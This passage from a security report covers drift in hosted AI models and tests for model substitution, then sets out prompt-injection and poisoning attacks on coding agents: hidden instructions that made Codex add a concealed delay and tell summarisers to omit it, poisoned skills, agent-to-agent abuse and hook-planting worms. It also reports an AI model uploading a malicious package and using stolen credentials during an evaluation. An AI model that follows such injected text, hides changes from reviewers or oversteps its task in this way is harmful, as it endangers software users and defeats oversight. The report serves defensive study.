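| An embedding model, base model or other coupled part | A changed file or setting, if the team keeps track of that part | Supply a malicious replacement |

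Changing a model's precision can even activate behaviour that someone planted, as in the quantization attack described earlier. But most drift happens because providers and teams constantly change models, servers and instructions for ordinary reasons, and sometimes make mistakes.

### A lesson in measurement from 2023

The best-known study of drift shows how easily a tester can misread it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, they asked each model whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took GPT-4's drop as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

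All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March version called nearly all of them prime, while its June version called nearly all of them composite. In most cases neither version actually checked for divisors. They concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that the test had not shown a loss of ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining and change little afterwards, from its behaviour, which regular fine-tuning can change a lot.

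Chen and colleagues later published a balanced test with both kinds of number, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, barely below the June version. If the June version's accuracy on the primes was still 2.4%, it must have classified 99.8% of the composites correctly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The same calculation for the March version gives about 70% on the composites, much higher than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Their test excluded composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may explain the difference. The decline on the balanced test is still substantial, but it is 33 percentage points instead of 95.

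Another of the paper's tasks, counting "happy numbers" (defined by a rule about sums of squared digits), suggests what had changed. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The instruction had largely stopped helping by June. In an October 2023 summary, Narayanan and Kapoor listed this sensitivity to prompts as a general problem in evaluating language models, because a result may depend more on the tester's prompt than on the model.

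A change in a model's behaviour can break a working product even when the model's answers improve. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which would have broken a program that ran the answers directly. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June score rose to 70%, so the code itself had improved.

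An update can also repair a system by accident. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. Its exact-match score rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with a later version, at least partly because the March version often failed to write its actions in the format the harness required.

Average scores can hide much of this change. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some for the better. Models also vary between runs without any update. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. A tester needs to measure this ordinary variation before attributing a difference to drift.

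### What providers have reported

The 2023 study was limited to observing the models from outside. Providers have since published explanations of what caused three episodes, though outsiders mostly cannot verify them.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

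OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

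Users supplied some of the data that changed GPT-4o, although nobody attacked it. A coordinated group could try to change a model this way deliberately, which would be a form of data poisoning. OpenAI did not say in its account how many ratings that would take.

Anthropic's models drifted later that year because of faults in how the company served them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. From August 5, one bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the system distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The system also tended to keep a user on the same server, so a few users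 were affected much more than the average suggests. Customers who reached the same model through Amazon or Google were affected far less.

Another fault, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The hardest bug to find involved numerical precision. To choose the next token, the server ranks the candidates by probability. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around one form of this in December 2024. In August 2025 they installed what they thought was a complete fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method of ranking. That method sometimes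 gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. On September 12, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. The technical explanation followed on September 17, about six weeks after the first fault began.

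In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again reported worse results. This time the causes were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the developer interface and the servers that ran the models were unaffected. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, then reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to delete an agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests.

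The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Customers had some evidence of their own because Claude Code kept records of their sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. Many of the symptoms she described match Anthropic's account, though it does not confirm all of her claims. Her analysis suggests that a team should record what its agent does as well as whether it finishes the task, since a change in how the agent works may be visible before the results get worse.

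### Whether a service runs the model it names

A customer who notices drift may also wonder whether the service still runs the model it names. Many companies host open-weight models or resell access to other providers' models. They charge by the model's name and could save money by answering with a cheaper model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found silent substitutions on commercial gateways. An attacker who took over a gateway could substitute a backdoored model in the same way.

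Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a way to check whether a service is running the open-weight model it claims to run. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and generates many from a genuine copy of the model. The tester scores all the answers with the same method and records where the service's answer ranks among the others. If both models are the same and run in the same way, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts is evidence of a difference. The test can use ordinary prompts, which matters because a dishonest provider could recognise special test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

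*AgentProv* (2026) identifies the model behind an agent by which tools the agent chooses in a set of test situations. It reports detecting the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs it compared.

A test also has to avoid flagging honest providers. An honest provider may turn a model's reasoning mode off, add standing instructions or use the developer's official lower-precision version. The customer still gets the named model, but its answers look different. When Lu and colleagues switched reasoning off in an open-weight model, three of the six existing tests they tried, including the rank-based one, rejected the honest service every time. AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration, although the researchers had to rebuild it from its description, so the original might do better. This result doesn't contradict AgentProv's perfect detection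 record, since a test that raises too many alarms can still catch every substitute.

Larger tests can make false accusations more common. If an honest service runs in a different configuration from the tester's reference, a larger test is more likely to detect the difference. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference, quadrupling the test's size raised the average false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

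Their own method starts with a list G of every configuration the provider may use. For each configuration g, the tester collects genuine examples and calculates pᵍ, a measure of how well the service's behaviour fits that configuration, where a small value means a poor fit. She rejects the provider's claim only if

max pᵍ ≤ 0.05, taken over every g in G,

which means that the service fits none of the permitted configurations. An honest provider is using one of them, and the method ensures that the value for that one is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. The chance of a false accusation is therefore also at most 5%, provided that the list is complete and the genuine examples are representative.

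In 18 combinations of model, harness and tasks, CertClaim's false-accusation rate was never clearly above 5%. Its average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, was 0.992, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method did worst on models made by merging the original weights with those of a closely related model, with an AUC of 0.877. Some of these merged models behaved more like the original than the original itself did when run in another permitted configuration.

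A provider might also substitute a model for only a fraction of requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The tester uses the genuine weights to calculate how surprising each token of the service's answer is. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²,

where sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is the average surprise that the genuine model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. Provider settings tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore adjusts for one common setting, called temperature, which controls how random the answers are, until the scores balance around zero. A few answers from another model will still stand out. The tester counts those with a score above 3 and compares the number with a threshold based on permitted configurations. For 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

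On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. They created dishonest services by mixing answers from different models. With 10% of the answers replaced, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and they cost less than 16 cents. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform and giving long answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

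These tests all need a trusted reference. Mei and colleagues' method requires the genuine weights, so it cannot check a closed model. Lu and colleagues' method can check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own service, but it cannot check the developer's service itself. The tests also don't show whether the genuine model is safe. If the named model has a backdoor, an honest provider will serve it with the backdoor, just as a poisoned model can have a valid signature.

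### A regression test

A team that buys a closed model from its developer can at least compare the service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. A regression test does this by repeating a fixed set of tasks and checking whether the results have got worse. If the team's agent passed 184 of 200 tasks (92%) at approval and now passes 172 (86%), the team needs to know how often a gap this large would occur if nothing had changed.

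If the two runs are independent, the usual measure is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p is their average and n is the number of tasks in each run. The result is

z = 0.06 / √(2 × 0.89 × 0.11 / 200) ≈ 1.9.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5.5% of the time. That is suggestive but just misses the common 5% threshold. With 400 tasks in each run and the same pass rates, z is about 2.7 and the probability is about 0.7%, which is good evidence that something has changed.

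Repeating the same tasks allows a better comparison because the team can see which results changed. If 16 of the 200 tasks newly fail and 4 newly pass, the net loss is still 12, but z is now (16 − 4)/√(16 + 4), or about 2.7. If 30 newly fail and 18 newly pass, the net loss is the same, but z is only about 1.7. A few hundred tasks can therefore be enough to detect a large drop, especially if the other results are mostly stable.

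Detecting smaller drops takes many more tasks. If the pass rate fell from 92% to 89%, the team would need roughly 1,500 tasks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% threshold. Anthropic's routing fault would at first have been even harder to detect, because it misrouted only 0.8% of requests. If each task took one request and every misrouted request failed, the pass rate would fall from 92% to about 91.3%, and z would reach 2 only with more than 11,000 tasks in each run.

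Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A team that made 52 independent comparisons a year at the 5% threshold would have a 93% chance of at least one, so it makes sense to repeat the test before investigating an alarm.

A regression test would probably catch broad drift, such as a faulty update that makes an agent worse at ordinary coding. But like a benchmark, the test would miss a backdoor if none of its tasks contained the trigger, because the agent's true pass rate would stay the same.

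The tests for model substitution might be better at catching a backdoored copy of the approved model, because they compare patterns in the answers as well as success rates. CertClaim could distinguish a model from fine-tuned versions of it almost perfectly, which suggests that further training often leaves traces in ordinary output. But the researchers didn't set out to detect backdoors, and an alarm would show only that the model was different. If the model already had the backdoor when the team approved it, the tests would have no change to detect.

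### What an approval covers

An approval applies to one version of a system. For an agent, that version includes the weights, tokenizer, chat template, any adapter or embedding model, numerical precision, serving software, standing instructions and harness. The test results are evidence about that combination, so they become less reliable when any part is replaced.

Pinning limits drift by keeping as many of these parts as possible unchanged. A team that runs its own model can pin every file and program. A team that uses a hosted model can request a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one, instead of a general name that may later point to an updated model. This protection may be temporary. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, after which developers had to move to a newer version.

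Pinning a model's name would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, in which servers ran the correct model incorrectly, or the 2026 Claude Code problems, which came from the harness and its settings. Pinning also does not help when the world changes, and a team that keeps an old model for too long may miss security improvements. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, a well-known prompt for bypassing safety rules got GPT-4's March version to answer 78% of sensitive questions directly, compared with 31% for the June version.

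The main security problem is that unexplained drift makes tampering harder to notice. If the agent's behaviour changes every few weeks and nobody investigates why, the team will come to treat such changes as normal. An attacker who had no part in the earlier drift can then alter the model without being noticed.

A dated record of every known change helps a team identify the changes it can't explain. Suppose the team's tests raise 20 alarms in a year, and 18 of them disappear when the team reverses a change it had recorded. It can then investigate the other two, first by checking the hashes and signatures of any files it holds and then by asking the provider about the parts it can't check. In the meantime, it can go back to an earlier version. But a matching date doesn't by itself explain an alarm, because an attacker who knows the update schedule could make a change on the same day. The team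 should test a planned update as thoroughly as the version it first approved.

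## Prompt injection as a way into the software supply chain

An agent running the exact model its team approved can still write malicious code if an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The team in the earlier example accepts bug reports from anyone. If the agent follows hostile instructions in a report, it could put malicious code into a release that thousands of other projects install. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text reaches the model through a document rather than the user's request.

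### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Before each step, the harness joins its standing instructions s, the user's request u and the retrieved material d into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates

P(next token | s, u, d).

Every token in the model's input can affect its output, whoever wrote it. The chat template puts markers around each part of the input, and a carefully built harness prevents outsiders from forging them. But the markers are only evidence of where a passage came from. The model learns in training how much weight to give that evidence, and nothing in its computation forces it to treat outside text as material to read rather than instructions to follow.

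Database programmers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the vulnerability to mixing developers' instructions with third-party text without a reliable boundary between them.

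Developers train models to give retrieved text less authority than the user's request, which makes injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. An agent can't ignore every instruction it retrieves, because it may need the steps in a bug report to reproduce the bug, or the installation instructions in a project's documentation to install the right packages. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write a malicious instruction that appears to serve it.

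Khodayari and colleagues measured how much evidence of a passage's origin affects whether models follow injected instructions. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing real injections and supplied the pages in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. Smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials when the page was reduced to plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which can show, for example, that a passage came from a hidden comment.

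Even a 1% success rate is not very reassuring for an agent that reads all day. If each hostile text had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, but an attacker can rewrite a text that fails. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a problem that developers can't solve once and then stop working on.

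### From a bug report to a release

To attack the supply chain this way, someone must place hostile text in something an agent reads, such as an issue, a pull request, a dependency's files or a web page. The agent must then turn that text into something other people trust. It might commit a flaw that a colleague approves, or install a package whose code then runs with the team's credentials. In the example team, it could also change the version number, and the genuine pipeline would then publish the release with valid provenance.

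The most dangerous step in an attack may look ordinary. Researchers at NVIDIA tested an agent in Cursor, a popular AI code editor. Guardrails stopped the agent from directly running a command planted in an issue, but it installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the package ran hidden code during installation. Developers install packages constantly, so a guardrail that checks for suspicious commands is unlikely to block an installation.

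Unlike a backdoor, a prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, so their hash and signature still match, and an investigator who examines the model afterwards will find nothing wrong with it. The evidence is in the text that the agent read and in the harness's record of the session. The attacker may be able to edit or delete the text, in which case only the record remains, if the team kept one. An attacker also doesn't have to act before the team adopts the model. Anyone who can file a bug report can attempt an injection at any time, against every team that uses the same model.

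A prompt injection normally works only while the injected text is in the agent's context. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to get the agent to read the text again in later sessions.

### Instruction files that a dependency can rewrite

Many coding agents read a file of project instructions when they start a task. OpenAI's Codex looks for a file named AGENTS.md, where a team might record its coding conventions. Because the harness treats this file as trusted, anyone who can change it can influence every later task.

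NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes how a malicious dependency could inject instructions into a coding agent. The company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, built a small program that printed a greeting and used a malicious library. The team then asked Codex to change the greeting. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it wrote a file with instructions to ignore the request, add a five-minute delay to the program and conceal the change.

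Codex followed the instructions in the file. It also added a comment with an instruction for any model summarising the code not to mention the delay, and the summary of the pull request left the delay out. The red team had used one injection to produce a second, which targeted the summarising model that a busy reviewer might rely on.

This was a single staged scenario, and NVIDIA gives no success rate. A reviewer who read the code would have noticed the concealed change, because the published result visibly contains the delay and still prints the old greeting.

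NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. The next month, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, since the attacker must already be able to run code.

OpenAI's argument is strong for the attack NVIDIA demonstrated, because the malicious library was part of the finished program and its author could have put the delay there without involving the agent. But many dependencies, such as testing tools, run only during development and never reach users. A malicious testing tool could use the agent to add a flaw to the product, and the flaw would remain after the team removed the tool. The tool could also edit the source files directly, but its author would have to prepare the edit without having seen the code. An agent can fit the flaw to the code it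 finds, and NVIDIA raised this kind of adaptive attack with OpenAI.

The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can supply only text, such as a page of documentation. That attacker can't run any code until an agent reads the text, so the agent adds nearly all of the risk.

### Poisoned skills

A skill is a package of instructions, code examples and scripts that helps an agent with one kind of task, such as editing presentations. Developers download skills from public marketplaces much as they download software packages. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites one marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

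This attack hides harmful operations in skills' code examples and configuration templates, without ordering the agent to do anything harmful. Agents tend to copy these examples and templates into their own work and then run them. Experts wrote 81 such skills, and a language model expanded the set to 1,070, covering 15 kinds of attack. Almost half targeted the supply chain, for instance by changing where a package manager looks for packages.

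Qu and colleagues tested every skill in eight combinations of harness and model, with a routine request to process a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the tested models, judged whether the agent had refused, written the harmful code without running it, or run it. Two experts checked a tenth of these judgements and largely agreed. The researchers repeated each apparently successful attack at least three times and kept only those confirmed in most repetitions.

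| Harness and model | Ran harmful code | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
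| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

The rates include runs that ended in technical errors, so two of the rates are probably too low. Among the runs that finished, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the harmful code 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 in Codex about 10% of the time. These adjusted figures are valid only if the errors were unrelated to the attack.

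The paper's abstract compares rates of 11.6% to 33.5% for hidden examples with 0% for explicit instructions, but these rates measure different things. The rates for hidden examples count code that the agent only wrote, across all eight combinations, while the 0% counts code that the agent ran, in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only. Measured the same way as the 0%, the rate for hidden examples is 2.3% (25 of 1,070 skills), so they did work better than explicit instructions, but by much less than the abstract implies.

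Qu and colleagues also conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness's protections nearly redundant. OpenHands, an open-source harness, relied on the model's refusals, while Claude Code also reviewed permissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only five skills in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. But it ran 115 skills in total in OpenHands, compared with 25 in Claude Code, and most of the increase must have come from skills whose harmful code it had written in Claude Code without running. So the harness seems to have mattered a good deal even for this model, although the two harnesses also differ in other ways.

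A static scanner, which examines files without running them, flagged 90.7% of the skills. Only 27 of the 1,070 got past both the scanner and a model's own safeguards. All these results assume that the agent has already loaded the poisoned skill. Among hundreds of thousands of skills, agents might never load most of the poisoned ones, and the study did not estimate how often they would.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data might not stop this attack, because the user wants the agent to follow the skill's examples. The vendors confirmed four vulnerabilities that the researchers reported, and two fixes followed. OpenHands added a warning that material from a repository is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had worked before, though three cases are too few to show how reliable the warning is. In Codex, the sandbox let the agent change package-manager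 settings files because they were in its permitted workspace. The settings outlast the session, so a developer could install an attacker's package days later without using an agent.

### When one agent can call another

An agent may also read text that another agent wrote. In *I'll Just Call You*, a report for Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) found a dangerous case in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents.

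Anyone could submit pull requests to the repository, and one agent sorted them and could label and comment on them. A second, more powerful agent ran only when a trusted person called it in a comment. But the sorting agent commented from a user account with collaborator status, so the check on the second agent accepted its comments as a trusted person's. Security engineers call a program like the sorting agent a confused deputy, because someone without its authority can trick it into using that authority for them.

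Lisichkin tested the attack in a copy of the system. He submitted a pull request whose description asked the sorting agent to call the second agent. The sorting agent ignored his early attempts, which didn't fit the contribution guidelines it had to apply. When he presented the call as a step in the project's normal procedure, the sorting agent called the second agent, which carried out his request.

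The second agent's access token did not let it push code, but did let it edit other people's comments and approve changes. An attacker could have used the token to forge a convincing review of a separate, malicious pull request. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge that request, but it credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository.

Within days of his discovery, Google added two more workflows with a similar weakness. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted person asked for them. The second held a cloud key and the bot account's long-lived token. Lisichkin showed that a malicious issue could lead to the token being stolen, but he couldn't tell from outside whether a thief could use it to change the main code. Google said that changes in the public repository had to pass a further internal review before reaching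 its codebase, and confirmed a fix on July 21, 2026.

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable configuration was real, and other researchers had already made the live sorting agent post text they chose. But the case is better evidence of a design flaw than of an attack in progress, because Lisichkin tested the call between agents in a copy of the repository and credits Google's safeguards with preventing a compromise of the real one.

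### Package worms in coding assistants' settings

Criminals were already using coding assistants' files by then, mostly in cruder ways. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* describes a worm that compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registry for Python, from May 11, 2026. It stole credentials and altered the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code so that its code ran whenever the developer opened either one. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* identifies the change to Claude Code as a hook, a setting that makes the harness run a command at the start of every session. Uninstalling the infected package would not remove the hook.

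According to a timeline by the security company Aikido, the group behind the attack published the worm's source code on May 12 and encouraged others to run their own campaigns. One variant, Miasma, soon reached the software company Red Hat, which described the incident in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). On May 29, attackers used a GitHub account they had taken over through a malicious editor extension to put malicious code into 32 npm packages. They also changed configuration files to infect other developers who opened the same projects. Red Hat found no affected products and closed the incident on June 17.

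In June the worm also spread without anyone installing a package. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, explains that with one stolen GitHub token, it could add assistant settings to every repository the victim could change. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found the same fingerprint in more than 120 repositories. SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reported that 123 repositories still carried the malware on June 11, and that most of the cleaned ones belonged to organisations with a security team.

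The number of affected Microsoft repositories is less certain. Fogel writes that the worm reached 73, while SC Media reports that GitHub disabled 73. GitHub may have disabled some repositories as a precaution that the worm had not reached.

Most of these changes were not prompt injections. When a settings file contains a hook, the harness runs the command without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would offer no protection. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* argues that reviewers should therefore treat such a file as code, though hardly anyone reviews these files. By contrast, Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, lists the worm's file for Cursor as a set of custom rules, which Cursor loads as text for the model. An attack through that file would depend on the model following the rules. Dataminr also examined published code said to be Miasma's,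 which targets 15 AI tools.

### Hostile text on the public web

The worms show that criminals value access to coding assistants, but they don't show how often agents encounter hostile text in the material they ordinarily read. Two studies in 2026 searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for prompt injections.

Google first searched for common phrases from known injections. The search mostly returned harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection, so the company used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each passage and had people check the results. Many of the remaining injections were pranks, requests to leave a site alone or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were simple and seemed unlikely to work.

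Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 snapshot, but it does not give the number in either, so the increase may be a small number of pages. Google's examples fit its conclusion that attackers are experimenting and have not yet adopted the better methods that researchers have published.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Across this source and two smaller ones, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

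Both searches looked for known wording, so they would miss an attack like the one on skills, which contains no suspicious instruction. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Neither study measured how often hostile text appears in the issues, pull requests and package files that coding agents read most. The results suggest that a random web page is unlikely to hijack an agent, but they do not show that a project is safe if an attacker has targeted it.

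### Where injection and poisoning meet

Attackers can combine injection with a backdoor. In the Kerkoporta experiments, the backdoor's trigger reached the agent in a file or another tool result, the same route an injection takes. Because a trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction, a filter that searches retrieved text for commands could miss it, and training the model to resist injected commands wouldn't necessarily help.

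An injection can also change a model's weights indirectly. Suppose hostile text causes the team's agent to write insecure code, and the team later fine-tunes its model on records of successful sessions, as Zhan and colleagues did in their experiment. If the agent also completed the user's task, the compromised session would count as a success. The model would then learn from the insecure code and could write similar code even without the hostile text. One such record among 5,000 would probably have little effect. An attacker who succeeded repeatedly with similar text might have more effect, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

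The same could happen on a larger scale if agents publish compromised code and documentation that developers later collect for training. The injections already on the web are less likely to reach a training corpus. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, and converting a page to plain text usually removes those parts. How often injected output reaches a model's training data is unknown.

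### Harm without an attacker

An agent can put the supply chain at risk even when its model has no backdoor and nothing it reads is hostile. A language model writes package names by choosing probable tokens, and sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But a criminal can ask the same model common programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and register packages under those names that contain malicious code. The next agent that invents one of those names will install the criminal's package without an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

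The risk depends on how often models invent package names and how consistently they repeat them. Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. If, for illustration, one name in 1,000 were invented, 100 developers' agents would request about 35 non-existent packages a month. A criminal could exploit only the names registered before an agent requested them.

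AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* records a 2026 case in which an AI model supplied a malicious package itself, during a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic carried out with the company Irregular. The model, Claude Mythos 5, was pursuing a fictional target when it came across setup instructions that named a dependency nobody had created. It wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to the real PyPI. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model had treated the upload as part of a simulation.

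The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It collected credentials on one of them, a security company's scanner, and the model used these to enter more of the company's infrastructure.

In this and two related incidents, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It considered Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying of the three cases because the model had gone to great lengths to upload the package.

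The evaluation had given the model a hacking task, so the incident is weak evidence of how an agent would behave during ordinary development. According to Axios, Anthropic said that guardrails would have blocked the behaviour. But as far as the published accounts show, nobody had poisoned the model or injected hostile text. A criminal could have exploited the missing package name in the same way, and the 15 affected systems were not part of the test.

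## Why teams integrating agents rarely check the model

Before a team deploys an agent, it usually checks something, such as the licence, the provider's contract or the packages that come with the harness. It is harder to tell how many teams consider that the model itself may already be compromised. The evidence comes from interviews, code in public repositories and surveys by security vendors, and most of it addresses this question only briefly.

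### What teams do check

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023) reports interviews with 12 engineers about how they choose models. The engineers looked for a model that suited the task, downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them and compared the results. Almost all valued popularity, and they commonly chose models from large technology companies, which they trusted to clean their training data. When asked about difficulties, 10 mentioned missing information, 9 said models performed differently than their authors claimed, and only 3 raised security or privacy. One of those 3 worried that missing training logs could conceal a backdoor.

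The same study found that 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face (3.2%) had verified their identity, and that only 0.21% used signed commits, which tie a change to its author's key. These figures predate today's coding agents and model-signing tools, but Cisco's 2026 report on AI security found that most model repositories still offer no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model or whether anyone has modified it, according to IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated*.

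In September 2025, ten practitioners from eight companies discussed supply-chain security at a summit organised by a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation. One question was whether they had a process for choosing safe third-party models. Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, report that teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks, and also considered legal approval and where their data would be stored. Some of those checks may have tested the model's behaviour, but the summary does not describe them. The participants also discussed recording models' hashes and training data, so this small group of specialists knew about the problem.

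In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) of Adelaide University searched public GitHub code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe, for instance because loading them could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) mentioned across 5,040 repositories. The most frequently mentioned was a model that Hugging Face uses for testing. The next was a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which appeared in 449 repositories.

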